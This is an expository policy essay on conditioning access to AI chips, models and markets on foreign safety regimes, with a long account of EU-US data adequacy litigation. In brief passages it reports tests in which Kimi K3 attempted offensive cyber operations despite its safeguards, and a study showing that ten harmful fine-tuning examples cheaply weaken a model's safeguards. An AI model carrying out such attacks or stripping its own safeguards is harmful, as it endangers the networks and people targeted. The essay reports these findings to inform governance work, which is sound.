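# Conditioning access to AI models and compute on foreign safety regimes

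## How access can depend on another country's rules

A country that controls something other countries want can limit access to those whose rules it judges good enough. This is called conditional market access. The European Union does this with personal data, and aviation, shipping and finance have similar tests. In artificial intelligence (AI), a country could offer access to advanced chips, leading models or a large market only to countries with adequate AI safety rules.

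The case for such conditions starts from the fact that AI crosses borders more easily than safety law does. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that people anywhere can use many models online, that a thief can copy a model exactly because it is a digital file, and that someone could release a pathogen designed with AI far from where it was designed. A British statute can govern what a foreign developer sells in Britain, but it can hardly govern how that developer trains a model in Beijing or who else receives it. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and run its trained parameters without the developer's permission. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that British and American government testers found that the model's safeguards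 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

Competition makes the mismatch worse. Trager and colleagues worry that a state may relax its rules to give its own firms an advantage, and that others will follow. Conditional access would discourage this because a state with lax rules would risk losing access to foreign models and compute. It is a plausible tool partly because so few countries control these resources. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whose abilities could endanger public safety).

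### Forms of recognition

An adequacy finding is one jurisdiction's formal decision that another's rules are protective enough to let trade or transfers flow freely. Officials from both sides may discuss it at length, but the judging side decides alone and by its own standard. Saluste's *Cross-Border 'Data Adequacy' Frameworks under GATS Article VII* (2025) explains that under the EU's data law, a finding can allow every company in the foreign country to receive personal data without further steps, whereas contractual safeguards, the usual substitute, cover only the companies that adopt them. The EU's highest court set the test of "essential equivalence", under which foreign protection must match the EU's in substance but need not be identical.

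A mutual recognition agreement is a treaty under which each side accepts the other's tests, inspections or certificates, and sometimes its rules. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) counted more than 130 such agreements in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*. The ordinary kind covers only testing, and neither country changes its requirements. For example, a laboratory in country A tests a radio against country B's requirements, and B then admits the radio without testing it again. An AI version might let a British institute check a model against American rules, which would spare the developer a second round of tests without changing British safety law.

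Mutual recognition of rules is far more ambitious. Country B admits a product because it satisfies country A's law, even though B's own requirements differ. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two examples, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, and both depend on unusually deep economic integration and shared political institutions. Countries that want a less ambitious arrangement can sign an equivalence agreement, in which the importing country keeps the discretion to decide, often case by case, whether the other's objectives and checks match its own. In practice, this is close to an adequacy finding made under a treaty. Saluste notes that World Trade Organization law on services allows countries to grant recognition either through an agreement or on their own.

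A third party can also judge a country's rules. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify a country's system of oversight rather than individual firms or products, a method they call jurisdictional certification. The organization would check whether a country had written the agreed standards into law and whether its regulators could reliably enforce them. It would have no market of its own to close to uncertified countries, so member states would have to penalize them through their own trade laws.

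Company-by-company licensing works quite differently from making access depend on a country's rules. An exporter needs a government permission, called an export licence, to send a controlled item to a foreign country or person, and officials consider the item, the buyer and the intended use when deciding whether to grant one. American law lets the Commerce Department bar supply to a listed party, or by destination, end use or category of user, including nationality, according to the legal-affairs publication Lawfare. A whole country can therefore face a licence requirement without anyone having examined its AI law. In November 2026 the United States required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Brazil and three other countries, citing the risk of diversion, but exempted qualifying buyers with American headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule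 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Such licensing gives a data-centre operator good reason to screen its customers, but gives its country's parliament much less reason to pass a safety law unless the licensing authority makes clear that such a law would count in its decisions.

### Import conditions and export conditions

An import condition limits who may sell into a country, while an export condition limits who may receive its chips or models. Trager and colleagues propose an import condition under which states would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an export condition under which only countries that comply with an international agency's safeguards could import state-of-the-art chips.

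Import conditions put pressure on countries whose firms sell AI abroad, and the pressure grows with the size of the market that imposes them. A country that buys AI but exports none can ignore them. Export conditions depend on scarcity, so they put pressure on countries that can't make their own chips and have little effect on a country that can.

Export controls and import bans also take effect at different times. Export controls operate at the border, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) values them because they can stop a dangerous build-up of computing power before it happens. An import ban typically arrives after the developer has trained the model. A model shut out of one large market can still leak or serve customers elsewhere, so the ban protects people mainly by changing what developers and their governments do in advance.

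### Compute, weights and remote access

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and it comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Because chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, a government can hold back a shipment until the destination country meets its conditions. After delivery, it can only threaten to withhold the next shipment.

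Model weights are the billions of numbers that make up a model, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run a copy, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Weights can be sent abroad as quickly as they can be downloaded. A government can prohibit the first transfer, but it can no longer withhold the weights once copies circulate. The United States put the weights of the most advanced closed models on its control list in January 2025, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the category in November 2026.

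Remote access means using a machine or a model without possessing it. A customer may rent chips in a foreign data centre through a cloud service and run its own software on them. Or it may send requests to a developer's running model through an interface (usually an API, which lets one program call another) and receive the answers. Export law has had trouble with both arrangements because the chips and the model's weights stay where they are. American officials issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 based on the view that remote access to cloud software is not an export. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) contrasts those opinions with a June 2026 order to the developer Anthropic, in which the government treated access through an interface as a controlled release.

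The United States regulates rented chips differently. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued a rule that it said was meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round shipment restrictions (BIS 2026). A supplier needs a licence to supply chips that it knows will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

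These differences affect how much of a government's leverage lasts. Of the three, remote access to a running model is the easiest to revoke, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew its models within hours of the June order. A government that can cut off a service so quickly can make a powerful threat, but its promise of continued access may not be credible, and much of the incentive to comply depends on that promise.

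### When a government would comply

Political scientists have studied the same problem with a much larger reward, membership of the EU. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, explain when candidate countries adopted EU rules by the size and speed of the reward, the clarity of the conditions, the credibility of the promise and the threat, and the cost of adoption at home. A simplified version fits in one line. A government adopts the rules if

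p × V > C + A

where V is the value of access, p is the chance that compliance really secures it, C is the cost of the rules, and A is the value of the best alternative, which the government gives up by complying.

In an invented example, access to the newest chips is worth 100 to a middle-sized country. The burden of the safety rules, which includes regulators' salaries, slower products and political trouble, is 30. The country's best alternative, older chips and open-weight models, is also worth 30. If the government thinks compliance has an 80 per cent chance of securing access, the expected value of access is 80. That exceeds the combined 60 for the burden of the rules and the alternative it would give up, so it adopts the rules. If the chance is only 40 per cent, the expected value drops to 40 and the government refuses, although the value of the chips and the burden of the rules are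 unchanged. The break-even point is a 60 per cent chance.

A country that complies and is still refused might be able to fall back on its alternative. In that case the test becomes p × (V − A) > C. With the same invented numbers, the left side is 56 at an 80 per cent chance and 28 at a 40 per cent chance. The cost is 30, so the decision still changes, though only narrowly.

The threat must also be credible. Suppose the country has a 40 per cent chance of getting the chips without changing any law, perhaps as part of a trade deal. Compliance then raises its chances to 80 per cent, an improvement worth 40, which again falls short of 60. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier note that the side that needs the deal least can threaten most convincingly, but its superior bargaining power also makes its promise harder to trust. A country with a near-monopoly on advanced chips is in this position.

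The value of an alternative to American models depends on a government's needs and can change over time. In government tests that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 is therefore a poor substitute for a government that wants the best cyber capability, but it may be good enough for one that mainly wants office software. Repeated threats to withdraw access also give countries a reason to invest in substitutes. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the possibility of losing the American GPS signal led Europe to fund Galileo and China to build BeiDou.

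The model's record in Europe is good but not perfect. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found that candidates adopted EU rules only selectively before the EU offered membership, and that conditionality became the main driver afterwards. Conditionality worked less well in south-eastern Europe, where the promise of membership was less believable. The model also implied that compliance would slip once countries had joined and membership could no longer serve as a reward. Instead, most new members complied with single-market law better than most old ones, with Poland the main exception. However, EU members remain subject to a common court that can impose fines, while a country that has just received a shipment of chips faces no comparable constraint. The inequality is therefore better at showing whether a change in credibility makes compliance more or less likely than at predicting what a particular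 government will do.

### Five questions for any condition

Real schemes differ in ways that alter each term of the inequality, and five questions bring most of the differences out.

1. Who decides? It may be a technical regulator, an international body or a head of government. Where politicians have the last word there is room for diplomatic override, which means granting, refusing or withdrawing recognition for political or commercial reasons instead of on the stated criteria. Override makes compliance a less certain route to access and non-compliance a less certain route to exclusion.

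2. On what criteria? Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier observe that vague conditions lead governments to procrastinate, do too little or take the wrong measures. Clear criteria with a low floor have their own weakness, regime shopping: a developer moves its activity to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules that still gives access to the market.

3. What does a country lose if it fails? A delay in licensing and a complete cut-off are very different values of V. A heavy penalty is not automatically the stronger one, because the country imposing it also loses sales, and may not go through with it.

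4. Who can challenge the decision? A right of appeal for a rejected country protects it against arbitrary refusal and so makes the promise more reliable. A right for citizens or companies to attack an approval as too generous may protect the standard, but it also means that a court can take away access on which others have come to rely.

5. Did practice change, or only paper? In the invented example real enforcement costs 30. Suppose that passing a statute and leaving it unenforced costs 5 and secures access just as well. A government that counts only its own gains will then choose the statute. Even genuine enforcement proves little about the condition if the country would have adopted the same rules anyway.

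## Proposals to certify countries before they get chips or sell AI

In 2023 Trager and colleagues worked out in detail how their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries. They modeled the system on those used for aviation, shipping and preventing money laundering.

### The International AI Organization

The countries involved would first have to agree on a minimum standard. Trager and colleagues assume that the leading AI countries will already have begun to regulate their own developers, and they sketch a standard with three kinds of licence. A developer would need the first for each model trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example a trillion trillion arithmetic operations. Before training, it would have to tell the regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use. The developer would also need a licence to operate as a firm, which would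 depend on its security and its record of compliance. The third licence would be for any data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Its operator would have to account for every chip it bought and turn away unlicensed firms and projects. The rule against serving unlicensed customers would also cover a developer that stayed in an uncertified country and rented chips in a certified one.

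The IAIO would then examine each country's laws and its ability to enforce them. A country too small to build its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms directly, but the country would still have to impose any penalties itself. Countries with the most advanced AI industries might get reserved seats on the board, since they may refuse to join a body they can't influence.

Inspections could leak secrets. Countries with weaker AI industries might use the IAIO to learn how the leading laboratories train their models, as scholars believe some states did with nuclear technology at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Trager and colleagues therefore want national regulators to inspect the laboratories, while the IAIO inspects the regulators. Some knowledge would still have to cross borders. If an American laboratory found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the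 computation, the licensing threshold ought to fall, but the American government could hardly explain why without giving other countries a valuable hint. It could recommend a lower threshold without giving reasons, or it could brief the director and a few staff in confidence, as governments do when they share intelligence with the IAEA. Trager and colleagues expect that frontier countries will still withhold some information. The arrangement would also leave the IAIO knowing least about the most dangerous laboratories, because it would have to judge American or Chinese oversight largely from what those countries' regulators chose to show it.

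Members would enforce certification through trade, by banning imports of AI products unless every country in the supply chain was certified. The ban would extend to goods that a company had developed with the help of AI trained in an uncertified country. Taken literally, this covers a car whose braking software a programmer wrote with a coding model trained in such a country, but a customs officer can't tell from the car which model the programmer used. Trager and colleagues point to timber certification, in which auditors follow the wood through every owner, and to new technical standards for marking the origin of digital files. But software is much harder to follow than wood. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that by 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, that users increasingly published altered versions of existing ones, and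 that skilled attackers can often defeat watermarks and similar defences. A ban on only the models and AI services sold directly would be far easier to enforce because the seller is known, but it wouldn't cover goods developed with AI, such as the car.

Members could also refuse to send advanced chips or models to uncertified countries. They would need a rule to stop a buyer refused by one member from going to another. Trager and colleagues note that certification would probably be necessary for such exports but not sufficient, because governments restrict them for other reasons too. This makes certification much less attractive, since a country could pass all the required laws and be certified but still get no chips.

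The plan leaves out AI that a state builds under its own authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues exclude it mainly because arms control is slow and private firms do most of the advanced work. American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, while the American government invested about $3 billion. Trager and colleagues also expect civilian standards to influence military ones. But the exclusion would be easy to exploit. A certified country could import chips for a commercial data centre and later hand the building to its army, or move a developer's riskiest project into a defence programme, and the IAIO would have no mandate to examine either.

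### Enforcement as a condition of certification

International agreements often fail when someone has to punish a violator. If country C breaks the rules, countries A and B both lose money by cutting off trade with it, so each would rather leave it to the other. Trager and colleagues propose that, after some lead time, a country could keep its certificate only if its own law banned trade with uncertified countries. A member that kept trading with C would lose its certificate, and the others would have to stop trading with it too. Punishment would therefore happen by default, and members would have to act together to prevent it, which is why Trager and colleagues say the rule reverses the usual collective-action problem.

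Suppose that AI trade between countries A and B is worth 50 a year to each of them, and that trade with C, a small country, is worth 10 to each. Under an ordinary agreement, A can keep its trade with C by ignoring C's violation and hoping that B will act. Under the stronger agreement, A would still keep that 10 but lose 50, because B would cut it off for not enforcing the ban. Since trade with B is worth more, A enforces the ban, and B does the same.

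Now suppose C is a large market that refuses to join. Trade with C is worth 50 each to A and B, while trade between A and B is worth 20 to each. As members, A and B each keep 20 and give up 50. If A leaves, it loses its trade with B but regains its trade with C, so it goes from 20 to 50. B is then the only member, and its own law forbids it to trade with anyone, so it leaves too. Both countries end up with 70, which is what they had before the agreement. Their governments can foresee this, so they would probably never sign. C's refusal can also make sense. If trade with A and B together is worth 30 to C, and the safety rules would cost it 40, it will stay out even if it is certain that they will ban trade with it.

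More generally, a country has reason to stay and enforce only if

M + S > X

where M is the value of its trade with the other members, S is the value it puts on the extra safety that membership brings, and X is the value of its trade with the outsider. In the example, A would have to value the extra safety at more than 30.

Trager and colleagues warn of a version of this danger. If a key country left, others might follow, and the agreement could fall back to a weaker form in which countries are asked but not required to enforce it. They accept that the stronger form would take more political will to launch. The example suggests that a large market can do the same damage by never joining.

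The order in which countries join therefore matters. If D and E, each as valuable a trading partner as B, join before the bans take effect, A's trade with other members is worth 60, more than the 50 it could get from C, so A has reason to stay. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could start the IAIO and that their trade policies would draw in the rest. This is plausible if the founders account for most of the market, but much less so if either the United States or China stays out.

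A small membership also makes enforcement easier to avoid. Two members can agree on an exemption for C in a single meeting, but a country that wants one will struggle to get it if forty governments must agree.

There is some evidence that trade penalties help. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, which found that treaties enforced through trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. This finding is not decisive, because governments may accept strong penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey.

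### The Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in 2024 and posted in 2025, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement would rely on the scarcity of chips, rather than the size of members' markets, to encourage compliance. Its parties would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that complied with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency (IAIA). A country would comply by regulating its frontier developers. It might require them to give notice of large training runs, assess the risks beforehand, protect their models from theft and submit to independent tests. The IAIA would monitor firms and data centres as well as governments, so it would deal more directly with AI laboratories than the IAIO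 would, although Belfield regards this as a difference of degree.

The agreement would need only a few active members, because the essential companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date too quickly for a country to stay at the frontier by stockpiling them, so the threat to withhold the next generation remains effective. And the restriction could be narrow. Belfield and his co-authors estimated elsewhere that the relevant chips are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

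Belfield would build the agreement in four phases and introduce the safety condition only in the last.

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and manufacturers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for the chips in its custody, so that if one goes missing the last recorded holder has to answer for it. Auditors make random physical checks.
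3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips. For example, a chip might have to answer a coded message within a set time, and a late answer would suggest that it is farther away than its owner claims.
4. The exporting countries withhold chips from countries that do not take part in the IAIA.

Random checks can work without covering every chip. If smugglers have taken 1,000 chips from a registry of 100,000, and auditors look for 300 chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. If only ten chips have gone, the chance is about 3 per cent. That low chance is acceptable for Belfield's purpose, since a frontier training run needs a great many chips. But the auditors must see the chips themselves, because shipping papers can be false. Gomes describes a network that used false papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia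 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Before the American authorities exposed the network, Belfield reported that most assessments considered smuggling relatively small and insignificant.

A registry can show where a chip is, but not whether its owner is using it to train a dangerous model that nobody has tested. The IAIA would have to judge the country's safety rules by other means. Belfield suggests that it begin by comparing what companies publish with the law and with the findings of government testing institutes. Later it could use coded signals that show whether a chip is busy but not what it is computing. Inspections of data centres would come last, and to protect trade secrets, inspectors might only check randomly chosen racks for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Such checks wouldn't show whether a country's safety tests are any good, but Belfield has good reason for caution,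 since fear for trade secrets led American drug companies to lobby against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s.

Military use remains a problem here too. The IAEA's statute requires the agency to ensure, as far as it can, that no one uses its help for military purposes. Belfield's version aims to prevent unsafe or insecure development, so a compliant country's army could presumably use imported chips.

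Belfield acknowledges that the agreement could look like an unfair division between countries allowed to have a powerful technology and countries that are not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that might resent it. He answers the objection that the agreement would antagonize China by arguing that export controls already shut China out, while the agreement would at least give it a way back in. This is fair in principle, but Belfield also thinks the IAIA would more likely consist of American allies without China. Chinese officials would have little reason to expect a body of rivals ever to certify their country, so they would do better to invest in Chinese chips and in methods that need fewer of them. Belfield thought China was years if not decades away from independence in chips, but Gomes points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong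 open-weight reasoning model in January 2025 while under severe export restrictions.

### Attaching the condition to the chip

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, would apply the safety condition to chips instead of countries. Under his safety-conditioned export framework, manufacturers that built tamper-resistant monitoring into their chips could sell them in more markets. Countries with no AI safety law could buy these chips because the safeguards would be built in.

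He proposes three initial rules. Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set size. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, which would prevent unauthorized copying. Chips would also have to check in regularly with an oversight body or have their performance restricted. This would give an exporting government some leverage after delivery, which it lacks with ordinary chips. Military users would not be automatically exempt, and offline systems could renew their licences periodically.

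The evidence would be hard to fake if the hardware worked as intended, but it would mostly show how much computation took place. This is a serious limitation because very little computation can be enough to weaken a model's safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2024) in which ten harmful training examples did so at a cost of less than $0.20. A training run that small would fall far below any sensible reporting threshold. Gomes envisages a later international system whose records would also show whether a developer had completed its safety evaluations, but he says that verifying total training computation at scale is still an area of research. Older chips without the monitoring would also remain in use for years.

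A government able to slow chips remotely could also use that power against a commercial competitor or diplomatic opponent, and buyers who feared this would look for other chips. Gomes proposes that several parties authorize any restriction, that every use of the power be recorded in a log open to independent audit, and that the rules expire unless governments renew them. Regional bodies linked to the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations or Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, would check compliance so that the countries that make the chips would not be the only judges. These safeguards would make the promise of continued access more believable, but requiring more parties to agree would slow action against a real violation.

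### Relying on foreign regulators

A country could begin on its own, without an international body or special chips. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) proposed such an approach for a law the British government was then preparing. Britain wants protection from models built abroad, but it would overreach if it tried to supervise every foreign developer itself. Under the proposal, the law would cover a foreign developer only if its systems threatened Britain with substantial and foreseeable harm, and even then the government would rely on a foreign regulator's assurances where it found them credible. Britain could still act directly to prevent harm in an emergency.

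For instance, an American regulator might assure its British counterpart that it had tested whether a model would help with biological weapons and found the safeguards adequate. The British regulator would accept this without repeating the tests. If British researchers later found an easy way round the safeguards, the government could intervene.

A foreign government that built a regulator Britain trusted would spare its companies some duplicate scrutiny. Without one, its companies would presumably have to deal with the British authorities directly, which is a mild penalty compared with exclusion. The policy's effect also depends on what counts as a credible assurance, since a government could accept a weak one from an important ally. It could also use a loosely defined emergency power against a foreign competitor. That power would come too late for an open-weight model that people had already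 downloaded. Caputo and colleagues propose offering the developers of such models free evaluations and safety certification, which might attract those who want to cooperate.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a more limited form of cross-border recognition. The company wants large developers to hire independent auditors every year, under common standards that would make the audits "interoperable" across jurisdictions, and it wants democratic countries to develop compatible safety frameworks. An audit done for one regulator could then satisfy another, as a laboratory's certificate does under a mutual recognition agreement. OpenAI separately calls for stronger export controls on chips, but its stated reason is to preserve American leadership, not to reward foreign safety laws.

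In a commentary on the framework, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) agrees that interoperable audits would reduce duplication. But she warns that industry could more easily shape a single set of standards, and notes that neither the common standards nor a meaningful pool of qualified auditors yet exists. The developers would also choose and pay their own auditors. Since the United States has only about five frontier laboratories, Khan suggests that government staff could do the audits. Foreign regulators that trust the US government might then find the results easier to trust.

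### How the schemes would judge the same country

The four main proposals differ in who makes the judgement, what they would withhold and what they would accept as evidence.

| Proposal | Who judges | What failure costs | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues) | An international body, with member states enforcing its decisions | AI sales to members, and possibly imports of chips and models | Safety laws and the regulator's ability to enforce them |
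| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | An international agency, with exporting countries enforcing its decisions | Large shipments of the newest chips | Company and government records, remote monitoring and perhaps inspections |
| Safety-conditioned exports (Gomes) | Regional or multilateral bodies that check the chips' records | Wider market access for manufacturers, and full performance for users | Signed records from the chips |
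| Reliance on foreign regulators (Caputo and colleagues) | The British authorities | Relief from direct British scrutiny | Assurances from the foreign regulator |

A country might pass a strict frontier AI law but employ only four people to enforce it. The IAIO should refuse to certify it, or offer to monitor its firms until it has more staff. The IAIA would start by examining documents, so it might approve the country at first and discover the weakness only when it asked to see the regulator's own test results. Under Gomes's framework, the country would still get the chips, which would accurately record large training runs, but the four officials would have no time to examine the records. Britain would have to decide whether to believe the regulator's assurances, and might be more inclined to believe them if it were also negotiating a trade deal with the country.

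## Data transfers from the EU to the United States

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has found American protection of personal data adequate three times, in 2000, 2016 and 2023. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, struck down the first two findings and was still considering an appeal over the third in November 2026.

### How the Commission makes a finding

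EU law restricts the export of personal data because a company could otherwise escape European privacy rules by processing its customers' records abroad. Article 45 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, provides the easiest legal route, which is an adequacy finding by the European Commission. A transfer to a country with such a finding is treated like one within the EU, according to the Commission's *Adequacy decisions*.

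A finding takes four steps.

1. The Commission assesses the country's law and practice. Among other things, it must consider the authorities' access to data for national security, people's ability to enforce their rights in court, and whether an independent regulator supervises data protection effectively.
2. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which consists mainly of the EU countries' own data regulators, gives an opinion. The Commission does not have to follow it.
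3. Representatives of the member states vote on the draft. A qualified majority, which takes account of population as well as the number of countries, can block it.
4. The Commission adopts the finding, which binds every member state.

The Commission must then monitor the country continuously and review the finding at least every four years. If protection is no longer adequate, the Commission must suspend, amend or repeal the finding as far as necessary, and it can do so immediately in urgent cases. It must also consult the foreign government about fixing the problem. Even after a repeal, companies can use other legal tools, most importantly standard contractual clauses, which are ready-made contract terms in which the foreign recipient promises to protect the data.

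The EU's data protection adequacy findings for the United States have covered only companies that volunteer to follow an agreed set of privacy principles, unlike, for example, its finding for the United Kingdom.

### Safe Harbor and the meaning of essential equivalence

The first American arrangement, called Safe Harbor, dates from July 2000. The US Commerce Department wrote the privacy principles after consulting industry, and a company joined by sending the department a letter signed by one of its officers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, promised to give priority to complaints that companies were breaking the principles. By September 2013, 3,246 companies had joined. But companies had to disregard the principles wherever they conflicted with the demands of American national security or law enforcement.

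In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from large internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian user of Facebook, then asked the Irish data regulator to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending his data to the United States. The regulator refused because it saw no evidence that the NSA had looked at Schrems's data, and because the Commission had already found American data protection adequate. Schrems sued, and the Irish High Court asked the CJEU whether the Commission's finding prevented the regulator from investigating.

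In *Schrems* (October 2015), usually called Schrems I, the CJEU held that a national regulator must investigate such a complaint even while a finding is in force, although only the CJEU can declare the finding invalid.

The judges also had to decide what "adequate" means, because the law did not define it. They chose a test of essential equivalence to EU protection, which a foreign country must in fact meet through its domestic law or international commitments. Its methods can differ from the EU's as long as they work in practice, so the Commission must examine both the rules and how the authorities apply them. Because so many people's rights were at stake, the judges left the Commission little discretion and told courts to review its findings closely. Courts must also take account of events since a finding was made, so a finding that was sound at first can later become invalid.

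Safe Harbor failed this test because its privacy principles bound companies but not the American government. The Commission's finding identified no American rules that limited the government's access to Europeans' data, and no effective way for Europeans to challenge that access. The judges therefore did not need to examine the content of the principles. They held that general access to the content of people's communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, and that a complete lack of legal remedies violates the essence of the right to judicial protection. But they ruled only that the Commission had not shown American protection to be adequate. They did not fully assess American surveillance law themselves, which left the Commission free to try again.

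Thousands of American organizations had received European data under Safe Harbor, according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Sinking the Safe Harbour*, and now needed another legal basis. Facebook continued its transfers under standard contractual clauses, as the CJEU later noted in its press release *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020).

### Privacy Shield

The Commission adopted a replacement, Privacy Shield, nine months after the ruling. *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) describes it as having more detailed rules for companies and stronger enforcement by American regulators. Better rules for companies could not fix the problem the judges had identified, so American officials also made commitments about surveillance. They pointed to a presidential directive, PPD-28, which set requirements for how intelligence agencies collected foreign communications,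 and they promised that an Ombudsperson would look into Europeans' complaints.

Schrems had rewritten his complaint to challenge Facebook's use of standard clauses, and the Irish regulator started court proceedings on 31 May 2016, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Litigation concerning Standard Contractual Clauses ('SCCs')*. That was six weeks before the European Commission adopted Privacy Shield. The CJEU gave judgment on 16 July 2020, in the case known as Schrems II.

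This time the judges examined American surveillance law directly. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows intelligence agencies to obtain foreigners' communications from American companies. The CJEU (2020) noted that a special American court approved whole surveillance programmes each year but did not check whether the agencies had properly chosen the individuals they targeted. A presidential order, Executive Order 12333, gave the agencies access to data on its way to the United States without court review, and PPD-28 still allowed them to collect some of it in bulk. The judges concluded that American law did not meet the EU requirement to limit surveillance to what is strictly necessary.

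Europeans also had no way to enforce the existing limits. In reply to a question from the judges, the American government accepted that PPD-28 gave people no rights they could enforce in court against the authorities. The Ombudsperson was no substitute, because the post lacked guarantees of independence and its holder could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. The judges therefore struck down the whole finding.

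The judges upheld standard contractual clauses, but on a condition that made them much harder to use. A company must check whether the law of the foreign country allows the recipient to keep its promises, and must stop the transfer if it does not. For example, a German retailer might store customer records with an American cloud company. The cloud company can promise confidentiality, but the contract does not bind the NSA. Applied strictly, the judgment therefore threatened many transfers under the clauses too, and Bruegel's *New challenges to transfers of personal data from the EU* warned that it might block them.

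The CJEU considered keeping Privacy Shield in force for a time to avoid a legal vacuum, but gave companies no grace period because the GDPR already allows certain transfers without an adequacy finding. In Computer Weekly's *Schrems v Facebook*, a lawyer predicted that businesses would ask regulators for time to change over without heavy penalties. Many businesses fell back on the standard clauses despite doubts about them. By 2026, most transfers from the EU to the United States used these clauses, according to Christakis, Propp and Swire in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*.

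### The Data Privacy Framework

A third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, took three years. President Biden signed Executive Order 14086 in October 2022, and the Commission adopted its finding for the framework in July 2023. Companies again join by certifying that they follow a set of principles, and the important changes apply to the US government. The order requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, and it allows agencies to collect data in bulk only for specific intelligence priorities that they cannot pursue by targeted means.

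The order also gave Europeans a new way to complain. A Civil Liberties Protection Officer considers the complaint first, and a new Data Protection Review Court can then review the decision. The court can examine classified material, and its decisions bind the intelligence agencies. Its judges come from outside the government, serve fixed terms and can lose their posts only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity.

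Despite its name, the review court is part of the Justice Department. The Attorney General established it by regulation, without a statute from Congress. Christakis and colleagues, who suggested this approach in 2022, explain the problems with the alternatives. Ordinary federal courts hear only plaintiffs who can show a concrete injury, which many people could not do in a privacy case. A statute protecting the judges from dismissal would almost certainly have led to litigation over whether Congress could restrict the president in this way. A regulation avoided that dispute because the executive can limit its own powers. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that a Justice Department regulation binds the executive while it remains in force.

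Under the arrangement, the United States also applies a small adequacy test to the EU. Europeans can use the review court only because the US Attorney General has designated the EU as qualifying, and Christakis and colleagues note that this designation depends mainly on how European surveillance law protects Americans' data.

In 2024 the Commission completed its first review of the framework. It concluded that the American authorities had put the main elements in place and recommended, among other things, that they develop common guidance with European regulators, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *First review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework*.

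### Latombe's challenge

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the CJEU, to annul the new finding. Schrems had reached the CJEU through an Irish court, but Latombe sued the Commission directly, as a private user of online services. The Commission argued that he had no right to bring the case, as Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains. The General Court did not decide whether he had that right, but it considered his arguments and rejected them all on 3 September 2025.

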